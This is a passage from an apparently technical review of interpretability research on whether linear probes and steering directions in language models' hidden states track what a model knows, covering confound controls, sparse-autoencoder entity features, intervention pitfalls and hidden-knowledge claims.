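If the external probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.534, the share is 0.034/0.50, or 6.8%. The published differences and shares imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual disagreements. At the best layers, they gained 0.030 to 0.081 and scored about 0.53 to 0.59. So the hidden states seem to contain information about what one model knows and another doesn't, but a linear probe recovers it poorly.

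The gap may also overstate how much model-specific information the self-probe uses. When Llama is right and Qwen is wrong, anything in Llama's states that reflects Llama's own recall pushes the external probe towards the wrong prediction for Qwen, so choosing these questions handicaps the external probe. The gap is still evidence of model-specific information, because the handicap exists only if hidden states reflect each model's own recall.

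Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that disagreements are simply harder questions, on which probes behave differently. They reply that greater difficulty should reduce the performance of both kinds of probe equally, whereas external probes fell further. But the way the questions were chosen would by itself make external probes fall further.

The layer-by-layer results independently support the recall explanation. On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew with depth. Attention carries information about the subject to the last token at roughly the stage where the advantage becomes reliable.

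In mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any depth. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem determines whether a model will solve it, and that any model's hidden states can represent that structure. The timing of the probe may also contribute. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for a mathematics problem but only 32 tokens for a factual answer, so most of the computation for a mathematics problem had yet to happen when the probe was applied at the end of the question.

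Much of the signal on factual questions comes from the names and nouns alone. In another test, the researchers replaced each question with a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C" and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. The replacement sentences left out what the question asked, so a trivia probe may mostly detect whether the model is familiar with the things the question mentions.

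*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controls for question difficulty more directly by comparing two attempts at the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave it logic puzzles and trained a linear probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. In 73 held-out pairs, each with one attempt that ended correctly and one that didn't, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time.

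Difficulty can't explain that result, since both attempts faced the same puzzle. But a fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well, so much of the information was in the visible text. Researchers also can't use this comparison to test a probe that reads only the question, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same whichever answer the model then gives.

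### Output confidence

A model that recalls a fact usually assigns a high probability to its answer, so a probe might only be detecting confidence. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after confidence is removed. The probe predicted the model's loss on each token in a collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than which facts the model knew. Loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability.

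Carmichael defined confidence as the probability of the model's most likely next token, and used a partial correlation to control for it. This removes whatever confidence predicts from both the probe's score and the loss, then correlates what is left. For scores p, losses l and a single control c, the formula is

r(p, l | c) = [r(p, l) − r(p, c) r(l, c)] / √[(1 − r(p, c)²)(1 − r(l, c)²)]

Suppose the probe's output and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation, controlling for confidence, is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, which is 56% lower than 0.5.

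The actual study ranked all the values first and also controlled for the length of the hidden state. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. This 43.8% reduction was the smallest among 14 models; the average was 60.3% and the largest 75.8%. Controlling as well for the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs, lowered the GPT-2 correlation to 0.211. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an average correlation of 0.014, so chance fitting does not explain the correlation that remained.

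The partial correlation that remained varied greatly between models. It was 0.313 for Mistral 7B and 0.255 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is below the level that Carmichael considers detectable. Llama has the same number of layers, number of attention heads and hidden state length as Mistral, so its training must account for some of the difference.

Training also mattered in two Pythia models with hidden states of equal length. Both had a clear signal early in training. The signal faded and came back in the 1-billion-parameter model, but it ended at 0.106 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model became better at predicting text.

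Llama-3.1-8B is also the model for which Aijaz and colleagues' probe did best. The two findings are compatible, because a probe may predict very well which facts a model knows and still add little information beyond the model's confidence. The two studies also used different labels, and the 60.3% does not apply to known/unknown probes. A token's loss is calculated from the output probabilities, so it is bound to be more closely related to confidence than the correctness of a factual answer is.

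Direct comparisons of probes and confidence measures as predictors of correctness give mixed results. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared them at predicting whether code would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.842 for DiffuCoder and 0.677 for Qwen2.5-Coder, while the confidence measure's was 0.838 and 0.703. Seo and colleagues found that asking for a one-word answer made confidence more informative. On new topics in ParaRel, this raised its AUROC from 0.595 to 0.731, above the 0.703 of the classifier on hidden states.

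On Kirin's logic puzzles, however, confidence in the first 48 tokens was almost useless (0.515), while the probe reached 0.758. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states.

Confidence may be a confound, or it may be part of what it means for a model to know something. A developer who wants to catch errors can use confidence as a baseline without training a probe, so a probe is worth training only if it catches errors that confidence misses. Carmichael's probes can do this. One trained only on Wikipedia text, allowed to flag 20% of the answers on question-answering tasks, caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring missed.

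Controlling for confidence can remove too much of the probe's signal. When a model recalls that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, the recall raises both the probe's score and the probability of "Honolulu". Subtracting everything that confidence predicts would also subtract part of the recall's effect on the score. For this reason, statisticians usually avoid controlling for a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. The split between 60.3% and 39.7% therefore does not separate the spurious part of the signal from the part that reflects knowledge.

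Cases where a model's confidence doesn't match its knowledge are more informative. A model that knows the answer may split its probability between "US", "America" and "United States", and so look unsure. A model can also be confident and wrong, and these errors show whether a probe tracks the truth or only the strength of the model's associations.

### Recall of the wrong fact

Cheang and colleagues studied such errors and illustrate them with Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. A model can use this association both to complete a true sentence about Obama's life in Chicago and to answer, wrongly, that he was born there. (Their own example of a true sentence says he studied in Chicago, but he taught law there and studied elsewhere.) By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may name Portland as her birthplace without relying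 on her name.

The experiments used 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues did the following for each wrong answer:

1. Run the prompt normally and store the model's probabilities for the next token, P.
2. Run it again while preventing the later tokens from attending to the person's name, and store the new probabilities, Q.
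3. Measure how far apart P and Q are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Call the error associated if the divergence is greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it isn't.

The divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The measure is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so an associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Some correct answers must also fall below the threshold, and unassociated errors can include some that the name moderately influenced. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

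For each kind of error, the researchers trained separate probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. They also tested two measures that don't use hidden states or attention. These are the AUROCs for separating the errors from correct answers:

| Method | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
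| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All the methods worked well on unassociated errors and badly on associated ones. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token states for unassociated errors still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, because little information about the person had reached them. For correct answers and associated errors, the average was about 0.2, and the two groups overlapped. This suggests that a probe can easily detect when little information about the subject has reached the last token, but has much more trouble detecting whether the information that did reach it answers the question.

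Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors because, like correct answers, they depend on the name, so a probe that reads attention to the name was likely to separate the two poorly. They acknowledge this, but point out that disrupting the hidden states of the subject and of the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, which the labels did not guarantee.

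*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varies the strength of misleading correlations and finds that they produce consistent, confident errors. Detectors based on confidence, agreement between answers or internal probes miss these errors.

A good overall score can hide this weakness. Associated errors were only 16% of LLaMA's errors. If the last-token probe kept its AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, its score on the natural mixture would be

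0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

Among the most popular subjects, the model made associated errors on 14% of prompts and unassociated errors on 34%, so associated errors were 29% of all errors. For these subjects, the same calculation gives about 0.86. People probably ask more about famous subjects than obscure ones, so associated errors may be more common in deployment than a test set of random entities would suggest.

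Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned one version to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and another to refuse questions that had led to associated errors, keeping the correct answers unchanged in both. On new questions of the type each was trained to refuse, the first version refused 82% and the second only 33%. The first version also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those originally answered correctly, so it had not learned to tell these two groups apart.

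An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72 for LLaMA. The probability of the answer scored 0.49 on the same kind of error. So the last-token state contains some information that separates true answers from confident false ones and isn't captured by the answer's probability. This was tested on only two models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and four kinds of fact about people, so the amount may differ for other models and facts.

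### What each control leaves standing

| Alternative explanation | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels | Shuffle labels among states at the same position | An AUROC lead of 0.28 and 0.26, for states from written reasoning |
| Dataset and topic | Test on new topics | 0.70 on ParaRel, compared with 0.58 from the question text |
| Difficulty for all models | Test where two models disagree | A lead of 0.015 to 0.034 on facts, and none on MATH |
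| Output confidence | Partial correlation | About 40% of the correlation with token loss on average, and very little in some models |
| Recall of the wrong fact | Test on associated errors only | 0.63 to 0.69 for probes on the last prompt token |

These figures come from different models, tasks and labels, so they can't be combined into one estimate. The controls also overlap, because a question's topic affects its difficulty, and difficulty affects confidence. None of these studies applied all the controls to the same probe.

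Memorisation is the easiest explanation to rule out, because researchers test probes on questions that weren't used to train them. Topic and shared difficulty account for much of the AUROC on ordinary test sets, but the advantage on questions where models disagree suggests that factual probes also detect something specific to the model. Cheang and colleagues' results indicate that this is mainly whether the model has recalled information about the subject. On a question about Obama, a high score is therefore good evidence that the model is familiar with him, but much weaker evidence that it will name the right city.

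## Does the model itself use the direction?

A probe can read information in a hidden state even if no later layer of the model uses that information. Suppose recalling a fact changes two coordinates of the hidden state in the same way, but later layers use only the first to determine whether the model answers. A probe that reads the second coordinate would classify perfectly, but changing that coordinate would not affect the answer. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state along it during a run and check whether the output changes. In studies of knowledge, they usually look at whether the model answers or declines.

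### Adding a vector and removing a component

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, and later layers then work from the new state:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a vector of length 1 and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. Projection instead removes the part of the state that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Afterwards v·h′ is 0 for every question. For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and projection gives (0, 4). A later layer could still write along v again. To prevent this, researchers can edit every matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream. If v is a row vector, the edit is

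W′ = W − Wvᵀv

and the edited matrix can only produce outputs perpendicular to v.

If steering changes the output, later layers respond to movement along v, but the model may not rely on v in normal use. A large push in any of many directions could disrupt an answer, and v may overlap with the direction of something else, such as a general tendency to refuse. Using projection to remove the activations' component along v comes closer to testing reliance. If the model then stops declining questions it doesn't know the answers to, something along v was contributing to its refusals.

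A projection that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information in other directions. In the earlier two-coordinate example (h1 = s + 3n, h2 = n), a new probe can still predict s with an AUROC of 0.66 after the perfect weight vector (1, −3) is projected out. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only n. In general, removing the difference of means makes the averages of the two groups equal, while removing w usually doesn't.

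### Why steering with a good probe can fail

If later layers depend on a state through its dot product with some vector u, adding a step θ to the state changes that dot product by u·θ. The probe's weight vector w need not resemble u. It may give large weights to coordinates that only cancel noise, or rely on a by-product that the model doesn't use.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reported an early test of this, using true and false statements and the LLaMA-2 models. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score from the average false statement's score to the average true statement's. In the two-coordinate example, this scaling gives the two steps compared earlier, (0.2, −0.6) along w and (2, 0) along the difference of means. If the model uses only the first coordinate, the step along w has a tenth of the effect of the step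 along the difference of means.

The prompt contained two labelled statements about the meaning of Spanish words, followed by a third for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added the step to the states at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. If D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

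A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. They calculated the effect on true statements in the same way, with the roles reversed. These are some of the results, with logistic regression (LR) compared to the difference of means (DM):

| Training data | Model | False to true: LR | False to true: DM | True to false: LR | True to false: DM |
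|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13B | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Cities | 70B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 13B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | 70B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 13B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70B | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Across the four training sets of true and false statements, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap in effect was large in the 13B model and much smaller in the 70B model.

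Part of the advantage may come from the length of the steps. Under this scaling rule, the step along w is as long as the difference of means multiplied by the cosine between the two. With a cosine of 0.3, like those Mehrafarin and Konstas measured, it would be less than a third as long as the difference of means. A longer step along w might have worked better. But both steps would have had the same effect if the 13B model had used the probe's weights to read truth from its states, so it probably read them differently.

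The last two rows of the table show how steering can mislead. Those directions came from nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet adding the difference of means moved false statements about 70% of the way to "true". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because true Spanish statements are also more probable as text (the correlation was 0.95), but they list the result as one they could not explain.

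The difference of means doesn't always work either. Braun used it to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviours and found that the effect varied widely between behaviours and that some inputs moved in the opposite direction. Steering was more reliable when the two groups of states separated clearly along the line between their averages, and when the differences within pairs of examples pointed the same way. Known and unknown questions don't come in natural pairs, so only the first condition is easy to check for them.

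### Features for known and unknown entities

The best-known experiments on whether a model uses a knowledge signal are those of Ferrando and colleagues. They did not steer with probe weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

a = JumpReLU(hW_enc + b_enc)

h ≈ Σ a_j d_j + b_dec

The list a has many more entries than h. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Each entry a_j is the activation of one feature, and d_j is that feature's direction in the space of hidden states. Training minimises

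‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in a)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the state accurately from few active features.

The autoencoder learns d_j to help rebuild the state, not to separate known from unknown, so d_j is more like an activation pattern than a weight vector. Researchers use the known/unknown labels only after training, when they choose among the finished features.

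Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2. They scored each feature by the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones. They calculated separate scores for players, films, cities and songs, and chose as the "unknown" feature the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They chose a "known" feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The unknown feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known feature on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

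Both features are imperfect detectors. On songs released after the training cutoff, Gemma 2 2B's unknown feature was active for 53% of titles and its known feature for 6%. But the features don't just respond to improbable tokens. In general text, the correlation between their activation and the token's probability was at most 0.07.

For the steering test, the researchers took 100 questions about unknown entities and gave them to the chat version of each model. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. In Gemma 2 2B:

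- Adding the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types.
- Adding the known direction reduced refusals slightly. The model had declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, and with this direction added it made up an answer.
- Removing the unknown direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals.

As controls, Ferrando and colleagues added the directions of ten random features at the same layer and strength. This tests whether any change of that size makes the model decline, but not whether the unknown direction overlaps with a more general refusal direction, such as the one Arditi and colleagues found for harmful requests. However, the autoencoder was trained on the base version of Gemma, before chat training taught the model to decline questions it could not answer. They conclude that chat training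 used a signal that already existed.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the unknown direction still increased refusals and removing it reduced them, but adding the known direction did not reduce them.

The researchers also looked at attention, which carries facts about an entity to the last token. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract these facts attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction at the end of a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known direction to an unknown name increased it. They compared each feature with ten random ones on 100 prompts and counted the comparisons in which its effect on attention was significantly greater:

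| Model | Known feature increased attention | Unknown feature reduced attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown feature did reduce attention, in 9 of 10 comparisons.

These results allow two explanations for the refusals. Later layers may respond to the unknown signal by producing a refusal, or steering may block recall, so that too few facts reach the last token for the model to answer. Both could be true, and in either case the direction affects what the model does. Steering had a smaller effect on what the model reports about itself. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know the player…?", it shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" as expected, but only slightly for unknown entities.

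### Choosing a direction by its effect

Researchers usually choose a direction because it classifies well and then test whether it affects the output. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) instead chose a direction for its effect on the output and then tested whether it classified well. Each question came with a passage, and the prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The direction therefore concerns what the model reads, but the method could also be applied to stored knowledge.

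1. At every layer, and at each token between the question and the reply, subtract the average state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones.
2. Add each of these vectors in turn while the model processes validation questions, and measure p, the probability that the reply starts with "un".
3. Keep the vector with the highest average of log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Classify new questions by the inner product of their hidden state with that vector, using a threshold set on validation data.

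If two vectors classify equally well but the model uses only one, choosing by effect rather than accuracy can tell them apart. But a vector might score well in step 3 just because it makes the word "unanswerable" more likely, whatever the passage contains. Step 4 checks for this, because such a vector won't necessarily separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

Lavi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on four datasets, with 2,000 held-out questions in each. The direction had an average F1 score of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma on the dataset used to find it, compared with 86.5 and 87.8 for a logistic regression classifier. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction. A method can detect a larger share just by labeling more questions unanswerable, but the direction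 also had a higher average F1 score on three of the four datasets. The classifier transferred better on the fourth, MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts.

We can't tell how much of this came from choosing the vector by its effect, because the two methods also compute the vector differently, one as a difference of means and the other by logistic regression. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to choose among the same differences of means by validation accuracy and compare the results.

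With a steering coefficient of 2, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At −2, they declined 19.4% and 2.0%. This strong effect is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the direction for its effect on the same validation questions. The more informative result is that a vector chosen this way also classified held-out questions well. After the researchers reset the threshold, it reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on a dataset that includes matters of opinion and questions without a scientific consensus, but only 59 to 62 on questions with false premises.

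### States that the model never meets

In Ferrando and colleagues' refusal tests, α was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the hidden state. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to the hidden state makes the state 2.2 times as long and turns it by 63 degrees. The model may never produce such a state on its own, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 2B answered Berlin without steering when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, but at 500 it began to describe him as a professional soccer player. From 800 to 1,000, its replies began with a stray "r" and called him Leo Barnhart. The first refusals came at a strength close to the length of the state, so the effect doesn't depend on the most extreme steering strengths. The attention tests are less open to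 this objection because they used a strength of only 100 for the Gemma models.

Even a modest push can work for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network that assigns a state to class A if the sum of three units is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and adding the difference of means turns both B states into A:

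| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first B state changes class only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. The second changes class through unit 1, which natural A states also use. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both changes as successes. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention on real models, including adding a difference of means, move states away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless if the shift doesn't affect what later layers compute.

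Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often this misleads researchers in practice. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the models on choosing pronouns and making verbs agree with their subjects. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers could switch them off and see which interventions depended on them.

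Checking how far the changed state lies from natural ones didn't identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, so these states were if anything closer to natural ones than those of other successes. A better test was to hold every later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same output, and measure how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

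In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention on verbs, in which the researchers searched for an effective direction but excluded those the model was thought to use. Searching for a strong effect can therefore favour unnatural pathways. Lavi and colleagues' method is less prone to this because they chose from a limited set of averages instead of optimising a vector freely.

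### When does a state represent knowledge?

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more of a representation than correlation. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three of their conditions into tests that researchers can run with probes:

- Information: the hidden states carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict it on held-out data.
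- Use: the model uses this information for its task. The test is to change the state so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. The output should get worse in a way that fits the property.
- Misrepresentation: a state can be wrong about the property. The test is to move the probes' predictions towards the true label, again leaving other properties alone. If the state was wrong, the output should improve.

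The change in the model's output has to fit the property that was removed. If a model uses whether a subject is singular, removing that information should bring the probabilities of "is" and "are" closer together. A switch from "is" to "was" changes the tense, so it would not be evidence that the model uses this information, even if it lowered the model's score.

*Representation in large language models (2025)* leaves out the third condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* applies all three conditions to a small network that compares pairs of inputs. Part of that network treats two different inputs as the same, and this misrepresentation helps explain a wrong output.

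A known/unknown probe with a high AUROC on new questions meets the first condition, at least for a property that correlates with knowledge. It meets the second only if removing the signal makes the model's choice between answering and declining depend less on whether the model knows the answer. A general loss of fluency would not count, nor would confusing players with cities.

Ferrando and colleagues' projection test comes close to Harding's, because removing the unknown direction reduced refusals. But their feature is mostly inactive on known entities, so removing its direction makes unknown entities look more like known ones and pushes the model towards answering. Harding's test would favour neither answering nor refusing. Harding also asks what else the intervention changed. Researchers could check this by training probes for topic, entity type and popularity on the same states, then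 comparing how much the probes' predictions change after the real intervention and after a random one of equal size.

Testing the third condition requires entities that the model doesn't know but whose hidden states look "known". The 6% of new songs that activated Gemma 2 2B's known feature are candidates. A researcher could move their hidden states to values typical of unknown songs and see whether the model declines to answer instead of inventing an artist. A rougher version of this test, steering all unknown entities towards "unknown", did produce refusals, but the steering was far stronger than a correction should need.

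The test must also match the property the signal represents. When a model gets Barack Obama's birthplace wrong, its "known entity" signal is still correct, and only a signal about that particular answer could be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2B that separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model answered. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". This is evidence that the feature carries information about whether the answer will be correct. Showing that the model uses this information would take the same kind of intervention as for the entity features.

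The weight vector of a known/unknown probe also needs its own test. The experiments on knowledge and answerability steered with autoencoder features or differences of means. Marks and Tegmark's results for logistic regression show that success with one vector doesn't carry over to another that classifies equally well.

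## Do hidden states hold facts that the answers do not show?

A model that answers "BMW" when asked who makes the Volvo B58 may still have hidden states that favour "Volvo Buses". If so, a probe could recover facts that the model stores but doesn't express. This claim is stronger than the claim that a probe can predict which answers will be wrong. Researchers disagree about how often models store facts they don't express, partly because the result depends on which output probabilities they compare the probe with, and partly because a probe can learn facts from its own training labels.

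### Ranking answers with a probe

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden if a score computed from the hidden states ranks answers better than any score computed from the model's output probabilities. They measure how well each score ranks answers with K, the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Their probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state for a question followed by a candidate answer, so it scores each candidate separately, unlike a known/unknown probe.

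The best output score in their tests was P(True), the probability that the model gives to "correct" when asked to judge an answer. These are Gemma-2-9B's scores for the Volvo question:

| Candidate | Correct? | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | no | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | 0.028 |
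| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the four wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a failure. "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8. The relative gap is (1 − 0.625)/0.625, or 60%. However, the probe scores every candidate below 0.5, so a developer who used a threshold of 0.5 would reject the correct answers too.

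The probe had a higher K than any output score in all twelve combinations of three models and four kinds of fact, with about 1,700 questions per model. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct, so the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other correct answer came up and that the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%. Chance is unlikely to explain this. For questions about spouses, the published counts imply an average of more than 100 different candidates per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the correct answer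 first.

The practical gain was small. The probe's top-ranked answer among the 1,000 samples was right 23.7% of the time on average, compared with 21.2% for the greedy answer and 22.3% for the most probable sample. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time, but a developer can't add a correct answer without already knowing it. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only 1.0 point over its greedy answers, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3. K depends on how well the probe ranks all the answers, including different names for the same thing, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first.

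### Separate probes for the right answer and the chosen one

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two probes on the same hidden states, taken at the last token before the model gives its choice. The "knowledge" probe learns to predict the correct option, and the "prediction" probe the option the model chooses. If the correct option is C and the model chooses B, the same state is labeled C for the knowledge probe and B for the prediction probe. Each probe has one weight vector per option and selects the option with the highest score.

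The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate, so the states contain the model's coming choice. The knowledge probe was sometimes much more accurate than the model itself, but only on some benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B: model, probe | Llama 3.1 8B: model, probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8%, 80.1% | 56.7%, 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (social bias) | 83.2%, 92.5% | 59.9%, 89.1% |
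| GSM8K (word problems) | 47.8%, 50.3% | 32.6%, 36.6% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2%, 65.4% | 54.7%, 54.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9%, 90.9% | 85.0%, 85.2% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3%, 72.0% | 75.7%, 75.7% |

The knowledge probe and the model selected the same option about 98% of the time on ARC-Challenge, but only about 62% of the time on TruthfulQA. If models often failed to express facts they had stored, we might expect a gap on MMLU, ARC and PubMedQA as well, and there was almost none. However, these tests include the correct answer among the options, and a model may recognise a listed answer that it would never produce on its own.

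Park and colleagues then changed the hidden states so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's. With a single direction for each probe and no offsets, their method, KAPPA, reduces to

h′ = h + (k − p) w_pred / ‖w_pred‖²

where k is the knowledge score of h and p is its prediction score. Suppose w_know = (0, 1), w_pred = (1, 0) and h = (2, −1), and that a positive score means option A. The model is about to choose A, while the knowledge probe favours B. KAPPA moves the state to (−1, −1), where both scores are −1 and both probes favour B.

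Applying KAPPA at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. This shows that changing the state along the prediction probe's directions can change the model's choice. It doesn't show where the better answers came from, because KAPPA also transfers anything the knowledge probe learned from its labels. When the questions had no answer options, a version applied at one layer raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%.

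### Can eight samples show that a fact is missing?

By contrast, Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models they tested hold no sizeable store of obscure facts that their answers don't show. For 96–98% of the facts they labelled unknown, models that answer directly never gave the right answer in eight samples. For models that reason first, the figure was 91–92%.

Eight wrong answers can't establish that a model is unable to give the right one. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly each time, it will fail all eight times with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. After eight failures on a single fact, the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is 31%.

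The label also makes a high percentage likely. With eight valid samples, an unknown fact has either zero or one correct answer, since two would make it weak. If every fact had the same chance p of a correct answer, the number of facts with one correct answer, divided by the number with none, would be

8p / (1 − p)

The reported 91–98% would then correspond to a p between about 0.25% and 1.2%. The true chances surely vary from fact to fact, and a rare correct answer may be a guess. Even so, the figures are compatible with a model that would give most of these answers at least once in 1,000 attempts, since even at p = 0.25% the chance of doing so is 92% for each fact.

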